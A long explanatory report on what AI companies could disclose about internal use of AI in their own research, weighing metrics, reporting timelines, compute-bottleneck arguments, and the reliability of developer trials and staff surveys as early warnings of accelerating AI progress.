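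Toner and colleagues arrange research skills as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of benchmarks for only the lowest two rungs. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next, because direct evidence about the top rung may arrive only shortly before full automation.

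A higher score can come from a better model, but also from better supporting software or from test answers that leaked into the training data. Chan and colleagues note in a summary of their work that tests can also become too easy, even the tasks that METR designed to last and uses to measure time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate). The problem remained late in 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

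One way round this is to report what fraction of software engineering tasks a model can solve in the company's own codebase, as Delaney and colleagues propose. New tasks keep arriving, so the test is harder to exhaust. But the company would have to decide how to count tasks of different sizes, and how much help a person can give before a task no longer counts as solved by the model.

Companies would also use these scores to report their internal lead, which is the difference between their best internal model and their best public model on the same tests. Toner and colleagues mark this as easy to collect. It is also one of the four items Charnock and colleagues would ask for first, though they want only a broad description, including any sudden jump in an area such as cyberattacks. A number would be more useful for an early warning, because readers could follow it from one report to the next.

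A growing lead could mean that research is speeding up, or just that the company is taking longer to release its models. The lead also depends heavily on when it is measured. It falls to roughly zero when a company releases its best model, and jumps when staff get the next one. A report from the week before a launch would look more alarming than one from the week after, even if the pace of research had not changed. Averaging the lead over the whole quarter would mostly solve this problem.

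### How much people still check

The remaining items concern human review. They matter for early warning because research can go only so fast while people have to read and approve what AI produces. If a company stops requiring that review, research could speed up and the risk of unnoticed errors could rise.

Charnock and colleagues ask what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method. A fall in this proportion would be the warning. Suppose that experts review 900 of 1,000 changes in one quarter, or 90%. In the next quarter, agents produce many more changes, and experts review 2,000 of 10,000. The experts are reviewing more than twice as many changes, but the share has dropped to 20%.

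The drop would not be worrying if most of the new changes were trivial, such as corrected spelling in comments. A steady 90% would not be very reassuring if reviewers had started glancing at changes instead of reading them. This is presumably why Charnock and colleagues want companies to report the method of review as well as the share of changes reviewed. They think collecting this information would place very little burden on companies.

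Chan and colleagues propose a more demanding version. A company would randomly sample AI output and record what review each item had, which defects people later found and how long it took to find them. This would show whether the review works, but it needs a new tracking system and an agreed definition of a defect, which is much harder to settle for research findings than for code. It is more useful for studying oversight than for early warning, because some defects are found long after the work is done.

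Charnock and colleagues also ask how long internal models usually run without a person steering them, with the options of seconds, minutes, hours or days. Longer runs suggest that staff are handing over larger pieces of work. Toner and colleagues think it is especially valuable to know how large and sophisticated those pieces are. They suggest asking companies for what fraction of improvements AI would deserve to be named first author.

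Running time is easier to collect than a judgement about authorship, since agents' logs contain the start and end of each run. But it can overstate how much work an agent did, because it includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The four choices are also too coarse for a warning. A model that went from one-hour runs to 20-hour runs would stay in the "hours" category, so companies should report the median and some measure of the longest runs.

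If companies would accept only a short list, the most useful for an early warning would probably be these seven:

- internal inference spending per dollar of research staff costs
- the division of computing power between training, experiments, internal inference and customers
- the ratio of AI-designed to human-designed experiments
- compute efficiency
- scores of the best internal model on research tasks
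- the average internal lead
- the share of training-pipeline changes that a person reviews

Researchers' time would be a good addition, but it takes more effort to collect than any of these except perhaps compute efficiency. Staff surveys and controlled trials of productivity could help with interpretation, though they have their own measurement problems. Even a full set of figures may be inconclusive. METR had extensive inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

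### When companies would report

Toner and colleagues classify information about AI use inside companies as a trailing indicator, and Chan and colleagues admit that many of their metrics lag. Such figures can still give early warning because they lag behind automation, but not necessarily behind its results. If agents ran half of a company's experiments last quarter, the models that come out of those experiments may still be months away. Benchmark scores can rise earlier, because a model has to be able to do a task before staff can hand it over.

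When companies report determines how much of that time outsiders get. Reporting at launch suits companies best, but it would keep the delays and gaps of release-based reporting. A fixed interval, such as 90 days, is easier to enforce because anyone can see whether a report is late. Evenly spaced figures also make changes of pace visible.

Reporting can be faster when events trigger it. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies first ask whether an internal system poses a higher risk than anything they have released, for instance because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If it does, and it also undermines the existing safety case (the structured argument that the company's internal use is safe), the company should send an updated safety case within 14 days. If the higher-risk system doesn't undermine the safety case, the company should send a quarterly report once three months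 have passed since its last one. The quarterly report can be short if little has changed.

If Mythos Preview undermined the earlier safety case, the 14-day rule would have required a report by 10 March 2026, four weeks before the public announcement.

This rule is weak because it lets the company decide whether anything important has changed. Charnock and colleagues point out that frequent triggers could also tempt companies to rush their reports or file them improperly. A rule about new models can also miss a change in how staff use an existing one. The researchers would therefore require companies to report new uses of models on privileged tasks even when the old safety case still holds.

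Growth in an existing use would still go unreported until the quarterly report. If that use grew as fast as the running time of OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, it would increase about fivefold in 90 days. Monthly figures in each quarterly report would at least show outsiders when the growth began. They should not cost much more, since Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models and sets up the reporting process.

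The time a company takes to prepare a report matters as well as the interval between reports. If reports cover 90 days and come out 30 days after the period ends, a change will be 75 days old on average when outsiders learn of it, and up to 120 days old. Outside review adds further delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models in Anthropic's August report had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that finding on 5 November, 113 days after the August report's cut-off date. To prevent such a delay, a 90-day rule would also need deadlines for publishing the figures and for any outside review.

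## The objection that automated research may not speed up progress much

Even if a company reports all of these figures on time, a government could wrongly take a rise in use as a sign that AI progress is accelerating. For example, the company's agents might write ten times as much code and propose ten times as many experiments as they did six months earlier, while its models keep improving at the usual rate because it has no spare chips to run the experiments.

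Something like this may already have happened. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Yet according to the Institute for Progress, benchmark data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, showed no recent speed-up as of August. That doesn't prove the alarm would have been false, since the share probably started very small and the models that the coding agents helped build may not have been public yet. But anyone with only the usage figure would have expected faster progress than the benchmarks showed.

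### What could hold research back

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that automating AI research would probably not accelerate AI progress on its own. Chan and colleagues cite them and other researchers in saying that a shortage of computing power could dampen any speed-up. An idea for improving a model is worth little until someone has tested it, and tests use chips. If the chips are already busy, additional ideas have to wait. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of released models.

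Good data may also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in data, and some of those gains, such as those from filtering web text, may be available only once. AI can help with a shortage. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop at which an employee of an AI company said he had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning. Generating environments this way probably works best for tasks with answers that a computer can check. The Institute for Progress warns that gains on such tasks may not carry over to messier work, so AI could get much better at mathematics and coding without improving much at anything else.

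Some knowledge also comes only from trying things in order, with each result shaping the next attempt. A thousand copies of an AI researcher can work in parallel, but none can learn from an experiment that hasn't finished. They may also duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this duplication as "stepping on toes", where doubling the parallel effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

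The workshop's sceptics could accept that automation would keep spreading. Some of them expected it to "fizzle", with each round of improvements too small to produce the next. Others appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a system that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole can run. On this view, AI takes over coding and running experiments, but people still have to invent new research programmes and operate the data centres. In both cases, internal use could grow for years while progress continued at its usual pace.

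A real speed-up could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. If a company's low-level code uses its chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that. Progress would jump while it did so and then slow again. A government could therefore correctly detect a speed-up and still be wrong to respond as if it would continue.

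### How well labour can replace chips

Economists can describe research as having two inputs, computing power for experiments and research labour, which may come from people or AI. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of computing power to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company with plenty of labour can make up for a lack of chips by planning its experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour soon has too little computing power to work with.

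Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this. If the two inputs have equal weight, it is:

output = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

In this example, computing, labour and output all start at 1. AI then multiplies the labour by 100 while the company's stock of chips stays the same.

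- At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to the square root of computing × labour. Output is √(1 × 100) = 10.
- At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. Output is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 0.505, which is 1.98.

So the same number of AI researchers makes research either ten times as productive or slightly less than twice as productive. In the second case, adding more labour hardly helps, because output can never more than double. The table shows some other values.

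| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.87 | 6.8 | about 100 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

Tom Davidson, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, discusses these limits in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He reports that Epoch AI used a value equivalent to an elasticity of 0.71, and that economists' estimates imply limits from about 2 to 100. The limit of 100 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87, at which a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress only 6.8 times.

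Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from researchers to computing. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing and researchers very good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which counted experiments near the scale of the best models instead of raw computing power. As models get larger, a realistic test of a new idea needs more computing power, so a company may be able to run fewer useful experiments even as it adds chips. In this version, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing unless the company could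 also run more experiments.

These two results are about as far apart as they could be, and the data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was one third of training computing at every company in every year. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments is for the same year and implies a very different ratio, although the definitions may differ. An error of the same size every year would cancel out, but if the ratio changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The companies presumably know what this ratio has been in every month since they were founded.

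By the same formula, a company with the same staff and 100 times as many chips would also get slightly less than twice the output at an elasticity of 0.5. That is hard to reconcile with how eagerly AI companies buy chips for experiments. Someone who believes in a low elasticity therefore needs something like the second version, in which the experiments keep getting bigger.

### When progress would feed on itself

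The example so far involves a single increase in labour. The more dramatic possibility is a loop in which better software lets a company get more AI labour from the same chips, and that labour improves the software again.

Daniel Eth and Davidson set out a condition for this in 2025, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Progress feeds on itself only if each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, yields more than one doubling of software quality. The number of software doublings per doubling of effort is the return to research, r. If AI does all the research and computing power never gets in the way, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months:

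| Return to research (r) | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI labour, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. A report would show complete automation in all three rows.

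Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They put both at about a threefold increase per year, so r is 1, which is on the boundary. Small changes in the inputs would move it above or below 1. They also cite Anson Ho's estimate, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that software progress is tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1. Another estimate they cite, 2.5-fold a year for the early stage of training at the largest scale, would lower it to about 0.8. Research effort may also be growing faster now that companies run so many agents. If effort grew ninefold in a year while software efficiency only tripled, r would be 0.5. Heavy use with ordinary progress would then be evidence that the sceptics are right.

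A return above 1 wouldn't be enough if chips are the bottleneck. According to Whitfill and Wu, an elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion unless software improvements make further improvements so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off, a case they find "fairly implausible". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the role of experimental computing to future research, so its conditions for an explosion don't answer this objection.

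Because today's companies still depend on people, Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how much better models would have to help for progress to become self-sustaining. They find that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's staff survey, which showed a fourfold uplift after a gain of roughly 16 points since early 2025. That works out at 9% a point, and they think the survey figure is very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold uplift over the same 16 points. They expect the percentage to rise as models improve, and they call the calculation very rough.

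This is a good reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by then. AI could still have been making research faster, since a company can work twice as fast for years without that speedup causing further speedups.

### Can AI get more out of each chip?

The examples with fixed computing power assume that AI uses it no better than people do. But a good researcher gets more from the same chips by choosing informative experiments, stopping bad ones early and predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that a company able to extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many. If AI became better at this than people, the limits in the table would rise.

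In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill, which they call experimental taste. They built eight research tasks, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models. To separate the thinking from the coding, they had one AI model propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a high-end chip, and up to 120 hours of elapsed time.

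Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert who made it needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months, rather than every 14 months as before.

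A multiplier of 2.3 matters for the compute objection because it is like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. With 100 times the labour and an elasticity of 0.5, it raises output in the formula from 1.98 to 4.5. Compute still limits output, but much less. At the low end of the confidence interval, output would be only 2.3, and at the high end 8.4.

But the multiplier may not carry over to real research at an AI company. Every task had a clear score that the coding model could compute quickly, and real research often has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the human experts had been able to see their scores. If Opus 5.5 lost as much, its multiplier would be about 1.1, and most of the gain in the example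 would disappear. The experiments were also tiny by the standards of a company that trains its models on many thousands of chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required new ideas. The models' final scores, regardless of computing used, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent change. This was much slower than the improvement in how little computing they needed to reach a good score.

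TasteVal gave every model its research problem. Choosing the problem may be harder, and it is harder to score because researchers don't always agree on which proposals are good. Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences in 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that human researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write proposals from literature ending in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. A proposal can match later papers and still be wrong, so this test is weaker evidence than TasteVal about whether an experiment will work. But it suggests that people still have something to contribute at the stage where the sceptics expect a bottleneck.

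Jaffe and Sherburn also added their result to the model of Cunningham and colleagues. In the combined model, if AI ran all of a company's research, the gains in experimental taste would make progress self-sustaining across most of the range of assumptions. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The sceptics could therefore be right about a partly automated company even if their opponents are right about a fully automated one.

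### Why a modest speed-up would still matter

Even the sceptics' figures allow for a speed-up that governments would care about. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software efficiency triples each year and that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold. Suppose computing power keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and AI doubles the pace of software progress, the most that an elasticity of 0.5 permits. Overall progress would then be about 1.4 times as fast, because software accounts for less than half of current progress. A capability expected in two years would arrive in about 17 months.

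At Epoch AI's elasticity of 0.71, software progress could be at most 5.7 times as fast as before. Overall progress would be about three times as fast, and the two years would shrink to eight months.

Neither speed-up would be an intelligence explosion, and the first would fall short of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is two years of progress at the earlier rate within one year. But Chan and colleagues point out that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. Losing seven months would matter if, for example, models became able to find security holes in hospital software and the defences took two years to build. The Institute for Progress accepts that fully automating AI research might only continue the current trend. It still recommends preparing, provided that the measures are cheap or useful for other reasons. Reporting seems to meet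 that test better than a ban on new data centres, which the institute fears a frightened public might demand.

### What companies would need to add

More data on internal use won't settle this argument. Toner and colleagues found that each side at the workshop could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. If AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect fast progress can take this as a sign of momentum, while those who expect slow progress can say the easy tasks are running out. Ho and Parker Whitfill, in an essay listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, call for experiments, because the debate's data and assumptions are "shakier than most people realize". But *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that experiments in the next year or two would involve AI that can't do the whole research process, so they would find diminishing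 returns even if a fully capable system would not face them.

Companies would therefore have to report the effects and bottlenecks of automation as well as its extent. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast their internal software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and internal inference, and what share of technical advances AI produced. The first two would give a much better estimate of the return to research. A company could also report how much computing its AI-designed experiments need to achieve the same gain as human-designed ones, which would be a version of TasteVal on real work.

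To estimate the elasticity, a company could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more chips and compare their results, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doubling is probably too small a change to be useful. In the equal-weights formula, twice the labour raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 41% at an elasticity of 1, and no manager can guess that precisely. It would be better to ask about ten times the labour, which would make output 1.8 times as high at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.2 times as high at an elasticity of 1.

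The most direct sign of a compute bottleneck might be how long approved experiments wait for chips. That wait should grow if agents are proposing more experiments than the company can run.

These figures would reduce false alarms, but some of them arrive later than figures on use. METR (2026) describes faster capability growth as an inherently lagging measure, because nobody can observe it until a model has the new capabilities. A sharp rise in use is best treated as a reason to check the other figures, and perhaps to ask for them sooner, but not as proof of acceleration.

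Suppose a company's internal use of its models rises sharply, while software efficiency improves at its old rate and the wait for chips doubles. The sceptics would be right about that company for the time being. But it would also have many untested ideas, and progress could speed up when its next data centre opened.

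## The objection that the variable cannot be measured well

Comparing internal use with software efficiency requires companies to measure both, and critics doubt that they can do it well. A company can easily count how much of its code AI writes, or ask its staff how much faster AI makes them, but neither number is strong evidence about the pace of research. Better measures take more resources, and several can plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Even Chan and colleagues, who want companies to track 14 metrics, concede that no single metric measures automation perfectly.

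### What companies have volunteered

So far companies have mostly published the easy figures.

| Company | Period | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2026 | AI generates 50% of new code |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | Staff uplift from Claude Mythos Preview averages "on the order of 4×" |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Claude wrote more than 80% "of the code we merge into Anthropic's codebase" |
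| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | "the typical engineer was merging 8× as much code per day" as in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | Agents do 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday |

Google's figure comes from an earnings call and covers the whole company, not just Google DeepMind, so much of that code is unrelated to AI research. The fourfold uplift appeared in the Mythos Preview system card in April. The two figures on code come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement that Axios covered on 4 June in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

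The share of AI-written code depends heavily on what counts as code. After Amodei said AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged code at "more like 50%". The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included everything that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone runs once.

Anthropic's later figure of 80% uses the narrower definition. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its software fails to credit Claude with some lines, and the other 20% includes code that other programs generated. But the share will soon stop being informative. It was in the low single digits before February 2025, and from 80% it can rise by only 20 percentage points, however much more code the agents write.

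### METR's trials

The uplift figures depend on people's judgement of their own speed, and METR has tested how accurate that judgement is. Between February and June 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects for $150 an hour. The developers described each task in advance. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

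Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but the developers thought that AI had shortened them by about 20%.

The slowdown finding is out of date, since the tools were much weaker than today's agents and some of the effect came from developers' inexperience with those tools. But the developers' estimates were off by 40 points, and errors like that are still a problem for every company that asks its staff how much AI helps.

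METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

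The trouble was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to one hour each, so all ten take 58 hours instead of 100, a saving of 42%. If the developer keeps the four tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

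METR's study had other problems too. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more developers. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models sped developers up, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. METR may pay more for shorter and more intensive experiments, or set everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

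An AI company could get around the refusals by making the trial part of the job. But some of its researchers would then have to work without their best tools, which would slow their work more as the tools improve. A company is therefore least likely to run the trial when the tools help the most, which is also when the result would be most interesting.

### What staff surveys measure

Surveys are much cheaper. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked them how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more their work was worth to their team because of AI (value).

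The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. One reason for the gap is that people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten is ten times as fast at that task, but if the dashboard isn't important, it adds little to the research.

Even the answers on value seem too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating the change. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be over-represented.

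Anthropic's fourfold figure had a more basic problem. When the system card came out, outsiders didn't know what question the staff had answered. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several things that "4×" could mean:

- AI is worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees with similar skills.
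- Last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI.
- AI does some large fraction of the work, such as three quarters.

Making everyone four times as fast raises output much more than hiring four times as many people, because the extra people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided. If the figure meant that everyone was four times as fast, Redwood Research would have cut its median forecast for a fully automated coder from four years to about 16 months. It thought a fourfold speedup was very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that people were really about 1.55 times as fast.

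In June, Anthropic reported a poll of 130 of its research staff. The median respondent claimed about four times as much output as without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". That wording should exclude unimportant dashboards, but it doesn't define output. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

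Early in Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, staff made several claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic checked, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had made.

### METR's review of an Anthropic staff survey

These weaknesses matter more when a company uses a survey to decide whether a model is safe. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that the survey could not support that conclusion.

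METR's main complaint was that the answer options were too coarse. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

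METR also doubted that employees could judge this accurately, given the errors in its 2025 trial. It saw the small sample and the survey's framing as lesser problems. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input to "ruling out or in" a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards lower estimates.

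Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five never answered the question directly, so Anthropic's report counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

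METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons outside the report. Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research, and METR had tested the model. Such evidence doesn't exist for a model that stays inside the company, so a weak survey would matter more in that case.

METR also objected that Anthropic was asking whether AI could replace a researcher, when AI could greatly speed up progress before it reached that point. Better questions wouldn't fix this. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, everyone surveyed could truthfully answer "no" during the acceleration that the survey was supposed to catch.

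### From one faster task to faster research

Because of Amdahl's law, even an accurate measurement of one task overstates the effect on the whole job. If AI makes a fraction p of the work k times as fast, the overall speed-up S is:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Here 1 − p is the time the unchanged work takes, and p ÷ k is the time the faster part takes. If coding is half the work and becomes ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

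| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

The formula also gives a check on the fourfold figure. If coding is half of research, even instant coding would only double the speed of research. For a tenfold speed-up to make research four times as fast, it would have to apply to 83% of the work. Either Mythos Preview helped a great deal with things other than coding, or many staff were thinking only of the tasks they give to Claude.

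These numbers may overstate the speed-up because they leave out any extra work that faster coding creates elsewhere. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. If a 100-day project includes 50 days of coding, cutting the coding to five days shortens the project to 55 days, a speed-up of about 1.8. If review then takes ten days longer, the project takes 65 days and the speed-up falls to about 1.5.

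### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

The formula also keeps the mix of work fixed, which doesn't fit Anthropic's numbers. With a fixed mix, code can't grow faster than the rest of the research, so if coding was half the work, its output could at most double, but Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what that eightfold increase implies. He assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. He then treats code and other work as two inputs to research, as economists treat computing power and labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research output is the square root of code × other work. Eight times as much code with no more of the other work therefore gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much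 research per person.

The surprising part is that the elasticity hardly matters:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At a low elasticity, extra code is of little use without more of everything else. People would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for other work. At a high elasticity, extra code is nearly as good as other work, so people move into coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same increase in code. These effects nearly cancel out.

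Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, and got between 2.3 and 2.7. Overall, he estimates that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5, although he notes that others at METR disagree.

The estimate is much more sensitive to how much time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa says he is quite unsure about this and uses 50% for simplicity. At an elasticity of 1, the uplift is 8 raised to the power of the coding share, so it is 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

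A bigger worry is that a line of code in 2026 may accomplish less than a line in 2024, because AI tends to write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who did tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's central value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's increase from 8 times to 4.4 times, and the uplift to about 2.

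Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models don't seem much wordier. This is a good answer to the point about wordiness, but not to the possibility that much of the new code is barely useful, because better models also make it easier to produce useless code.

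Kwa gives examples from METR of work nobody would have done by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Anthropic's essay reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's customer interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. But it would be wrong to count the fixes as four years of AI research progress, because nobody at Anthropic would have spent four years on them and making a service more reliable isn't AI research.

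These discounts multiply, so if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase becomes 2.7 and the uplift about 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess. Kwa also assumes that people use their time well, which may be wrong because writing code with AI is fun. He thinks an uplift below 2 would need very large effects of this kind and little help from AI with other work, and he points out that Anthropic's internal data could resolve some of the uncertainty. Until Anthropic checks that data, his calculation shows only that a large uplift is plausible.

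By mid-2026, careful readers of the same company's figures could put its staff uplift at 1.55, 2.5 or 4. Redwood Research suggests roughly converting uplift into progress by raising it to the power of 0.55, to allow for limited computing power, and assuming that the result affects two thirds of AI progress. Overall progress would then be about 1.2, 1.4 or 1.75 times as fast.

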